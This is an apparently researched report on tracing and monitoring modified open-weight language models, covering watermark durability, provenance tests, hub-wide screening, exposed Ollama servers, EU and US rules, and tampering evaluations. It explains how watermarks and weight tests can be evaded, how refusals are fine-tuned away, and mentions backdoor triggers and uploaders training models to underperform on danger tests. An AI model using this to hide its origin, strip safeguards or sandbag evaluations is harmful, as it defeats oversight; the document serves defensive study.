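*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether both watermarks in Llama 2 7B could still be detected after the model was modified. The table shows the percentage of 200-token texts that the detectors recognised as watermarked, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. Each test used 100 texts, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

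| Modification | Green-token watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99 | 95–97 |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100 | 91–97 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 50 | 68 |
| Adapter training on maths, 2,500 steps | 99 | 96 |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55 | 66 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 29 |

Watermarks survive compression, which is designed to preserve a model's behaviour, but ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally remove most of the signal. The results for fine-tuning on maths overstate how well the watermark survives, because the test texts were general prose. The watermark faded more in mathematical writing.

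The merges in the table are harsher than usual, since someone who downloads a watermarked model may not have an unmarked copy to merge it with. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic merges in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* and found a way to make the watermark more durable. At every training step, they temporarily merge the model with its unmarked original and train it so that the merged model carries the watermark. For one merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points and by up to 51. But fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% for text on the fine-tuning subject and 28–40% for text on other subjects, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

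A watermark also can't help trace models that developers have already released without one. Casper and colleagues add that making a watermark harder to remove tends to make it easier to notice.

### Merges, distillation and concealment

A family tree allows each model only one parent, so it can't represent a merge. In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of unrelated image models and fine-tuned the results. They compared the three merges with the three possible parents and correctly identified both parents of each. But the similarity scores didn't reflect how much each parent had contributed. One merge had a similarity of 0.98 to one parent and 0.19 to the other, although both had contributed equally. The parents of merges on the hub are probably harder to identify, because people often combine fine-tunes of the same original, which all resemble one another.

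Distillation leaves no trace in the weights if the student model starts from scratch, and Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher. If the student was fine-tuned from an existing model, a weight test will find only that model. For example, it would link OpenThinker, a Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, to Qwen but not to R1. Output tests might detect that a student resembles its teacher, but they couldn't easily distinguish a model trained on the teacher's answers from one built on its weights.

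Small adapter files are difficult to trace because they contain no parent weights to compare. An investigator would have to try the adapter on likely parents and see which combination works.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units and rearrange the connections to match, which leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. In the earlier example, putting the fine-tune's units in the order 3, 1, 4, 2 increases its distance to the parent from 0.06 to 2.8, almost as large as the independent model's. The rank correlation falls to zero, so the basic test would miss the link.

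Zhu and colleagues have a second test for such cases. In Llama and many similar models, each of these units has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone shuffling the units has to move both sets together. The test matches the units of the two models once with each set of weights, then checks whether the matchings agree. They agree for related models, however the units are shuffled, but not for unrelated ones. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like ordinary p-values. It still detected a Llama 2 fine-tune after the team replaced any one of 32 layer components with a newly trained version. It also works on models of different sizes, and it showed which Llama 3.1 8B layers Meta kept when it pruned that model to make Llama 3.2 3B.

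A more inventive disguise might still work. Output tests are easier to evade, and both Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade them. A company that recognised Stemma's questions could answer them with a different model. The training-order pattern seems harder to hide. The three fine-tunes that gave Kuditipudi and colleagues the weakest results escaped detection, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text and were therefore less useful.

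### Two trillion pairs

Comparing every model with every other quickly becomes impractical as a collection grows. A collection of n models has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two million models make about two trillion pairs. The 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face in late November 2026 would make more than 5.3 trillion.

Comparing two million models with one another would take a manageable amount of computation. Horwitz and colleagues measured the distances among 10,000 simulated image models in 35 seconds on a graphics processor, using one layer from each. Two million models have 40,000 times as many pairs, which would take about 16 days at the same speed. Language models have larger layers and would take longer, but the work is easy to divide among many machines. Getting the weights is harder for an outsider, because two million models would take up 10 petabytes if they averaged 5 gigabytes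 each. Hugging Face already has the files, so it is much better placed to do this than a university.

A test that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs would also produce about 20 billion false links among two trillion pairs. The weight tests can use a far stricter p-value threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, at which the expected number of false links is 0.002. The related pairs that Zhu and colleagues tested would still be linked easily.

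Most of the comparisons are unnecessary. Models with different architectures are rarely parent and child, so an investigator can first group models by architecture and compare only within each group. If two million models fell into 1,000 equal groups, 2 billion pairs would remain, a thousandth of the total. Real groups vary widely in size, and a single group of 200,000 models would contain 20 billion pairs. Comparing every model with 500 well-known original releases would take only a billion comparisons, but it would identify each model's family without showing the intermediate models between it and the original release.

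Another option is to store a compact fingerprint of each model, such as 1,000 weights from fixed positions. At 16 bits per weight, fingerprints for two million models would fit in 4 gigabytes, and a search index could find close matches without checking every pair. Shuffling the units would defeat this simple fingerprint. Horwitz and colleagues suggest training a neural network to produce better ones, but note that using weights as a network's input is difficult even for small models.

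### What a known parent leaves open

Knowing a model's parent helps establish which licence applies and which models to test first, but it is much less useful for predicting what the model can do. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a pretrained base, so a weight test should link them easily, but GLM-5.3 is far better at building exploits. Safeguards also vary widely among fine-tunes of the same release.

The size of the change in a model's weights doesn't reliably indicate how much its behavior has changed. Removing refusals can take little training and leave a model very close to its parent, while a long course of harmless training can move it much further away. Casper and colleagues say that researchers still don't understand well how far simple modifications can raise an open-weight model's capabilities. Even when a model's parent is correctly identified, someone would therefore still have to run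 the model to find out how it behaves and what it can do.

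## What could monitoring detect, and what would it miss?

Nobody can test the capabilities of every model on Hugging Face, so a monitor has to use public information to choose a small number to test.

### Public signals

A monitor could collect all of these signals without running a single model.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Names and model cards | Claimed purpose, training data, removal of refusals | Uploaders can write anything or nothing |
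| Declared parents | Likely capability, licence | Often missing, sometimes wrong |
| Downloads | Which files people take | One download may serve thousands of users or none |
| Quantized copies | Demand for running a model at home | Some accounts convert almost everything |
| Ollama's registry | Models that people can install with one command | No view of what people do with them |
| Public code | Applications, with their tools and instructions | Many projects have hardly any users |
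| Hosted services | Models that people can use without their own hardware | Only the host sees the requests |
| Criminal forums | Interest in misuse | Sellers exaggerate |
| Incident reports | Actual harm | Victims rarely know which model an attacker used |

Model descriptions are the easiest signal to collect, but they are also the easiest to fake and often omit basic facts. In the 10a Labs census, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the metadata for 21% of the original uncensored models didn't mention how their makers had removed the refusals. Ordinary models aren't much better documented. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, of which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence. Longpre and colleagues had to recruit four annotators to find basic facts about popular models, such as whether they were derived from other models.

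Requests for quantized copies may show demand earlier than downloads do. The account mradermacher takes requests in public, so a monitor could see which models people want to run at home before many of them have downloaded them.

10a Labs argues that application code shows more about how a model is used than anything on the model's page. In one of its cases, a GitHub user published two hacking tools built on an existing model from the Dolphin family. The user configured the model for malicious use through its instructions, connected tools and interface, without changing the weights further. Someone who examined only the weights would have found a general-purpose uncensored chatbot. 10a Labs also found 110 applications that mention Telegram, a messaging service where people with no technical knowledge can use a model through an ordinary chat.

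Hosted services are easy to watch because they publish catalogues. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including several that it advertises as uncensored. It commissioned one of these from Dolphin's creator, and other accounts then put 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. Catalogues don't show what customers ask the models for. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, points out that services running models for customers can monitor use much as application developers can. However, a service that advertises privacy or a lack of restrictions may not want to monitor it.

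Forums and incident reports provide the most direct evidence of harm, but they are hard to connect to a particular derivative. A phishing email, for example, is too short for anyone to identify the model that wrote it.

### Servers open to the internet

Ollama, a program that many people use to run models on their own computers, normally accepts connections only from the same machine. Some owners open it to the internet, on purpose or by mistake, and anyone can then list the models on the server. These lists give a rare view of what people run after downloading models.

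For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) contacted every IPv4 internet address once a day for a year on Ollama's default port. They found open servers at 152,137 addresses over the year, and at about 13,000 on a typical day. The servers listed 26,087 different model names in total. The number of names seen in one day rose from 1,797 in February 2025 to 5,643 in February 2026.

A single scan would have missed most of this. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 26.4% appeared only once. An address doesn't reliably identify a person or machine. Internet providers often reassign addresses, so some of that turnover may be the same computers at new ones. Most of the models were unremarkable. The most common was smollm2:135m, which has 135 million parameters and would be little help with a serious crime.

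Xu and colleagues collected the models' names but not their weights. An owner can store a modified model under any name, including that of the original release, and the scan wouldn't show the difference. The scan also checked only the default port. *Ollama Drama*, a smaller survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, covered all ports and found over 25% of the open servers on non-default ports.

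SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, looked for signs of intent as well. Over 293 days it found 175,108 open servers, at least 201 of which (about 0.1%) had standing instructions from a common "uncensored" template. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could read only the instructions that servers exposed. The count can also miss uncensored models, since they don't need such instructions.

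SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calls, and it treats this as evidence that they can run code and reach other systems. That probably overstates what the servers can do, because advertised support shows only that a model can write a request for a tool, and somebody still has to connect one. So even when a server is open, an outside observer can't see most of its scaffold.

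### What leaves no public trace

Private fine-tunes and conversations with a model on somebody's laptop never appear on a hub. Most scaffolds stay on the machines of the people who wrote them. A person can also load a small private adapter into an ordinary release, and a list of the models on that computer might show only the parent model's name.

Other gaps come from limits in how a search was done. 10a Labs didn't cover the Chinese platforms ModelScope and Gitee, and GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off results for common Chinese and Japanese terms. More work could close those gaps, but searching can't find models that their makers keep private.

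Private derivatives probably differ systematically from public ones. A hobbyist who wants recognition will publish a model, while a criminal group that has paid for specialist training has good reason to keep its model private. Monitoring public models will therefore find careless people and enthusiasts more easily than well-organised attackers. It still shows what those attackers can start from, because if a public derivative can build working exploits, a private group can download it and do at least as well.

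### A workable pipeline

Between mid-2025 and late November 2026, Hugging Face grew by roughly 2,700 repositories a day. A monitor first has to collect the page, file list and declared parent of each new repository. It also has to recheck older models, because their descriptions, download counts and copies change.

The second step is to remove duplicates. Checksums can identify exact copies, and declared parents or weight comparisons can identify quantized ones. This can save a lot of work, since about two-thirds of the repositories in the 10a Labs census were compressed copies. The monitor should record the number of copies as a measure of demand and test a few copies, since compression can change behaviour slightly.

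The third step is ranking. Han and Takahashi used a small version of such a process to choose models for their study of safeguards. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and used keywords to narrow these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each description covered the task, method, dataset and safety. The researchers read the best-scoring descriptions and usually selected three or four derivatives per parent model.

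That was sensible for a study that needed to know how people had made the models, but a safety monitor shouldn't prefer well-documented ones. A strong model with an empty page deserves more attention than a weak, well-documented one. The parent model's ability is probably the best single guide to which models to check first, because removing refusals takes little effort and adding capability usually takes much more. After that, the monitor could give priority to models that are trained on hazardous subjects, advertised for hacking, or copied unusually often.

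The fourth step is a short test of compliance and competence. In the hidden-gems study, around 30 questions were enough to discard most weak models. Only the remaining models get a full evaluation, with repeated attempts and a good scaffold.

Weights may offer another cheap clue between ranking and testing. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the parent's weights from the fine-tune's and break the difference in each matrix into separate directions of change:

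ΔW = W_fine-tune − W_parent = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in which the fine-tune's internal signals differ from the parent's, and σᵢ is the size of that change. The directions with the largest changes tend to correspond to newly learned behaviour. The method keeps the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, runs the fine-tune on ordinary text, and records how strongly the signals line up with each direction. It then flags any later input whose signals line up with a direction more or less strongly than the range seen so far.

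The nth ordinary input sets a new high or low on a given direction with probability 2/n, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. At 40 directions per layer, a 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, and the bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. In practice, one odd input often sets new highs or lows on several directions at once, so the false-alarm rate falls below 1% after fewer inputs.

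Zhong and Raghunathan tested this method on models with backdoors that make them drop their safeguards when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Across nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered replies, with false alarms below 1%. It detected 36% to 95% of questions about topics that other researchers had trained models to forget.

Those rates wouldn't hold when screening a hub, because the method reacts only when the trigger appears, and a monitor wouldn't know the trigger. The method is more promising for revealing undocumented training. By looking at which text activated the largest directions, the researchers found undocumented emphases in official chat models, including training on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The same procedure might show what an undocumented fine-tune was for, but it requires the parent model's weights, and nobody has yet reported using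 it to sort thousands of community uploads.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face has already tried scoring community models on a large scale. Its Open LLM Leaderboard began in the summer of 2023 and quickly became the standard ranking for open models, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that one of the company's teams had found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same setup. Hugging Face retired it in 2025. The company's *OpenEvals* page lists the number of models scored as over 11,000.

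That is the largest such effort so far, but the leaderboard took about two years to test 11,000 models, and users upload 2,700 new repositories a day. At that rate, 11,000 is about four days of uploads. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because many uploads are duplicates or image models that such a test wouldn't cover.

Little is public about the cost of testing models. *Chinese AI models storm Hugging Face's LLM chatbot benchmark leaderboard* quotes an announcement that Hugging Face used 300 Nvidia H100 processors to rerun the major models when it changed the tests in June 2024, but doesn't give the duration. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, one day would cost about $29,000 and one week about $200,000.

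The tests were changed because people were gaming them and scores were near the maximum. Public test questions had ended up in training data, sometimes on purpose. Some users complained that merged models scored higher than they deserved, because combining several parents that had each seen test questions compounded the contamination. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places under the new tests.

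A scoring mistake caused even larger moves. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how Hugging Face found in February 2025 that its software had been rejecting some correct maths answers because of their format. After Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions, the average on the maths test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. A safety monitor with the same kind of fault could rate a dangerous model as safe because its answers came in an unexpected format.

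The leaderboard also had the advantage that people submitted their models to it, because they wanted a high rank. Nobody would submit a model hoping to have it labelled dangerous, so a monitor would have to find the models itself. It would also have to keep its questions private, because some uploaders might train a model to do badly on a known danger test, the opposite of the gaming that Hugging Face faced.

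### Most alarms would be false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people publish 10,000 new models and five are dangerous. A screen catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

- true finds: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alarms: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- share of flags that are right: 4.5 / 204.4 ≈ 2.2%

The screen is fairly accurate, but nearly all the models it flags are harmless because harmless models are so much more common. At the prices in the Japanese test of GLM-5.3, evaluating one model on all 41 software flaws costs about $679, so evaluating all 204 flagged models would cost roughly $139,000. The hub gains 10,000 repositories about every four days, so repeating this for each new batch would cost almost $14 million a year.

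A second short test could save most of the money spent on full evaluations. If it also catches 90% of dangerous models, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and makes its errors independently of the first test, about four dangerous and four harmless models would remain, and fully evaluating them would cost about half a million dollars a year. The second test would also miss about a tenth of the dangerous models that the first one caught. Real tests tend to make the same mistakes, for example by misreading the same unusual format, so the actual saving would be smaller.

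Both calculations ignore the models that never reach the screen. Say that only 60% of all dangerous derivatives appear on hubs that the monitor covers, and that ranking keeps 80% of those for testing. The share found overall is

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 43%

The total is then about 8.3 models, five of them public. Ranking keeps four of those five, and the screen catches 3.6. The next table shows what happens when one number improves.

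| Improvement | Share of dangerous derivatives found |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2% |
| Hubs covered contain 70% instead of 60% | 50.4% |
| Ranking keeps 90% instead of 80% | 48.6% |
| Screen catches 100% instead of 90% | 48.0% |
| Screen wrongly flags 1% instead of 2% | 43.2% |

Wider coverage would help most, because the coverage figure is the lowest of the three. The system would find 72% with complete coverage, compared with 54% with perfect ranking and 48% with a perfect screen. But a monitor can only add more sites and can't make people publish, so most of this improvement may be out of reach, and better ranking could be the best practical investment. Reducing false alarms wouldn't find anything more, but it would nearly double the share of flags that are right, to 4.3%, and halve evaluation costs.

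An average can also be falsely reassuring. The system has a (0.80 × 0.90)⁵ ≈ 19% chance of finding all five public models. It would miss at least one about four times in five, and one may be enough to cause harm if it is as capable as the others.

The people running a real monitor wouldn't know what share of dangerous models it detects. They could fully evaluate 500 models that the screen had cleared, but even if they found no dangerous ones, up to about 0.6% of all cleared models could still be dangerous (the usual upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size). That could mean 60 missed models among 10,000 cleared ones. Mixing a few models already known to be dangerous into the queue would be an easier way to check the detection rate, as long as they resemble the ones people will make next.

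### Who monitors now

Government institutes mostly test original releases. CAISI (2026), the US centre, assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it on 16 June. CAISI noted that users running the model themselves could get around its safeguards, but it tested whether prompts alone could do so. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while the model was available only through Moonshot's servers. CAISI also tested GLM-5.3, which was a laboratory's new release rather than a community modification.

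The UK AI Security Institute considers tracing methods useful even though people can evade them, and it thinks the main obstacle is getting platforms to integrate them. Hugging Face could run the whole pipeline more cheaply than anyone else because it has the files, upload times and download logs. But its moderation relies mostly on complaints, and Casper and colleagues, who include a Hugging Face researcher, say such platforms can struggle to find models that break their rules. They list testing thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem.

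Original developers are also in a good position to track modified versions of their own models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of any method for tracing derivatives. Some developers may use one without reporting it.

Security companies and academics study derivatives, but usually in one-off projects. 10a Labs counted models without running them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested only about one in 430 of the repositories it catalogued. The newsletter Interconnects covers open models continuously, but it picks about 50 notable ones a month from 30,000 to 60,000 uploads, based on general interest.

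Enthusiasts may do the nearest thing to routine testing. Hugging Face's *Hug Contributors Leaderboard* page lists an "Uncensored General Intelligence Leaderboard" among the site's community rankings. Judging by its name, it is meant to help people choose an uncensored model. No government institute, hub or developer has published anything comparable for safety, so at present people would most likely learn of a dangerous derivative because a journalist, a security firm or an enthusiast happened to notice it.

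### The American advice

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, supported keeping the weights of powerful models openly available and asked the government to monitor the risks instead of restricting the models (NTIA, 2024). The report's *Recommendations* divide this work into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. NTIA recommends that the government choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses before a threshold is crossed.

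NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open ones. Restrictions work best during that time, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 give a recent estimate of its length. The model was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and similar on hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

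Measuring the runway only from original releases can overestimate it. A monitor that applied NTIA's method only to GLM-5.2 would have expected more than the two months it had before GLM-5.3. NTIA asks for "downstream indicators" but doesn't describe a programme for testing derivatives. It also admitted that the government did "not currently have the capacity" to monitor and respond to many of these risks. CAISI's work suggests that the government now has some of this capacity for major releases.

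### European duties after release

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires post-market monitoring of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Their providers must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use. For general-purpose models, the heaviest duties apply to those with "systemic risk", whose providers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model falls into this category, or will.

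Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (summarised by the law firm DLA Piper in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Regulators will generally presume that it does if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Few modifications at the time were likely to reach that level.

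The compute used to train the original model is often unknown. The law firm Freshfields says the modifier should then use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. An annex to the guidelines gives two ways to estimate compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

A threshold based on compute misses the modifications that matter most for misuse. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model that had been trained on 550 billion. Compute per token is about the same for both, so the attack took roughly 0.06% of the original compute, about 600 times less than the one-third threshold. Removing refusals can take even less. By contrast, an organisation that used 40% of the original compute to train a model further on mathematics would probably become a provider,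 even if the result was harmless.

The Commission could still argue that uncensoring a very capable model changes its systemic risk, since the presumption isn't the only test. Applying that argument to an anonymous uploader outside Europe would be difficult. BCLP also lists "a person who uploads a model to an online repository" among the guidelines' examples of providers. That clearly covers a developer publishing its own model, but less clearly someone who converts another company's model into a smaller file.

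The guidelines interpret the Act but aren't part of it, so the Commission can revise the one-third figure without new legislation. Anyone relying on the July 2025 version may need to check for a later one. The Act, as adopted, gave the Commission power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026.

### Is a late warning worth having?

The argument against monitoring is that people copy weights faster than institutes can assess them. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2 was released and published it nine days later. By then, anyone who wanted the model had it, and four weeks after that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. A derivative would normally take longer to assess, because no institute is waiting for it. On this view, money spent on screening model hubs would do more good if it went into decisions before release, when a developer can still withhold the weights.

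But defenders can still use information that comes too late to stop a model from spreading. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. It could still give a small business with an unprotected network a reason to fix the obvious problems quickly.

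A warning helps more when defenders can respond quickly. Browser makers can ship security fixes sooner if they learn that a public model turns published fixes into attacks. Hospitals and vaccine makers can't prepare for a new biological threat in a few weeks, so a late warning helps them much less, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights matters more. In any field, developers can also learn from derivatives of their last model before they release the next one.

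Finding a dangerous model may also slow casual misuse. The UK AI Security Institute says that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, although copies will remain. Monitoring is therefore a poor way to contain a dangerous model, but it looks worth the cost for defending against hacking. Even the expensive version of the hypothetical pipeline, at $14 million a year, would be cheap for a government if it gave software companies a few weeks' notice of a serious threat.

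### Privacy and publicity

Monitoring can intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Xu and colleagues asked open servers only for their model lists and software versions, and removed identifying details from the data they released. The earlier Censys survey sent each server two questions, one of which asked the model to repeat its standing instructions. About 1,500 of the 10,600 servers answered at least one question. The instructions might have included private business information, and each answer used the server owner's computing power.

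Uploaders have a weaker claim to privacy because they chose to publish. Still, although 10a Labs says it used only public information and didn't try to identify anyone, its list of redistributors gives one person's occupation and country. Another reason for care is that if 98% of the flags from a first screen are wrong, as in the calculation above, publishing them would falsely accuse about 200 people per batch of making dangerous models.

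Publishing even correct flags could help criminals, because a ranked list of the most capable uncensored models would save them the trouble of testing models, which is the hardest part of finding a good one. Monitors could instead give the models' names to the hub, the original developer and the affected software companies, and publish only totals and general findings. But then outsiders couldn't tell whether the monitor was missing models or flagging them unfairly. An independent reviewer with access to the full list could check a sample, and uploaders could have a way to contest a flag before a hub acts on it.

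## How should tests before release allow for later modification?

Once a model's weights are public, a monitor can find dangerous derivatives, but nobody can recall the original. Developers' last chance to hold a model back is just before release, so that is when they most need to know what others could turn it into. One way to find out is a tampering evaluation, in which testers modify the model as a misuser might and then measure the result.

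Few developers report running a tampering evaluation. Casper and colleagues checked the reports for ten popular model families from 2025, and only the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss described such an evaluation. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none described training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Some developers may have done these things without reporting them.

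The audit covers models released up to October 2025. Z.ai partly departed from earlier practice in August 2026, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing. But the GLM-5.3 model card gives scores on three hacking benchmarks and no results for a modified version. The omission is odd because Z.ai had just shown how much a base model it had already used for a public release could gain from further training. This is only one model card, so it isn't evidence of what other developers did in 2026.

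### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as it could, a process that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. The team assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model as such an attacker might, using the same training system as for its own reasoning models.

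The tests covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and would remain so after a little more fine-tuning.

The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability. The team then trained it further on tasks relevant to biology, with a web browser available, and measured it on four tests. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. Testing only the release version would not have shown what the model knew. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts.

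OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 without refusals and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one biology test and lost on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on protocol questions, and it clearly beat all three only on a new troubleshooting test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 with browsing by 3 to 5 points.

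Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Someone with far less than a million dollars could probably do both, which matters when deciding what kind of attacker the tests should assume.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking exercises, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. It then tested the model on professional-level exercises kept out of training. Any improvement was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded source code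 for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live system would risk being noticed.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might have slightly more biological capability than existing open models and that its hacking ability was well below the company's threshold for high risk. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

### How close was this to the worst case?

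The test was probably too harsh in one respect. Very few people who might have misused gpt-oss in 2025 had OpenAI's engineers or training methods, so the study may overstate what a criminal group could have done that year.

OpenAI's test is less convincing as an upper limit on what anyone could do. OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were small and that the hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A year later, Z.ai trained its own model on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, many built by AI agents, and its exploit-building scores more than doubled, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This shows that one unsuccessful training run is weak evidence of a limit, though it doesn't prove that gpt-oss had similar room to improve, because the two companies started from different models.

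OpenAI's account of the failures supports this, since it attributes most of the model's mistakes to general problems, such as giving up too soon, rather than gaps in its knowledge of hacking. Better scaffolds can help with some of those problems. OpenAI used fairly simple ones, and said that better scaffolds and further pretraining might have raised the scores. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss in 2028 will be able to use data, scaffolds and teacher models that didn't exist when OpenAI ran the study.

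The comparisons with other models are also uneven. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the open rivals looked weaker than they could have been, which exaggerates what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 understates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers might get by tricking it, but real users of o3 faced its safeguards and could be banned. A modified gpt-oss may therefore be more useful to a criminal than o3, even if it is slightly less capable.

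OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold for biology and had treated a later product, ChatGPT Agent, as reaching it. A model that performs about as well as o3 is therefore probably below the threshold, but there is no measurement of how far below.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's method depends on "a moving target", because it compares a new model with the other models that exist at the time. They also criticise the lack of external oversight. SecureBio's involvement partly addresses this second criticism, but OpenAI still set the threshold and made the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests, so OpenAI's caution had limited effect on what attackers could download.

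### What tampering finds that prompting misses

Most safety tests search for prompts that make a model misbehave. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with modifying the model. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, to suppress Llama 3 8B Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved several versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

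The table shows the percentage of hazardous biology questions that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing would get about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

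The circuit-breaking model shows the danger of testing only with prompts. An evaluator who tried all five prompt attacks would have seen the score rise by two points and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering raised it by 40 points. The fine-tuning attacks were short, using at most 16 weight updates. TAR resisted tampering much better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

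The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the team couldn't access, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Tampering is therefore useful for testing closed models too, because it gives a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve.

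All 65 models came from one small Llama model, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that tampering exposes suppressed abilities, but it tested knowledge the model already had, so it doesn't show how well a tampering test can predict new skills like those Z.ai added to GLM-5.3. On the original Llama, which had nothing suppressed, the best prompt attack scored four points higher than the best tampering attack, so a release test should include both kinds of attack.

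Developers have been slow to test how models hold up to tampering, even when they planned to release the weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include tampering.

### A release test with a safety margin

A tampering evaluation measures what a modified model can do today. People keep published weights for years, so the developer also needs to allow for later modifications. The following invented example shows one way to do this.

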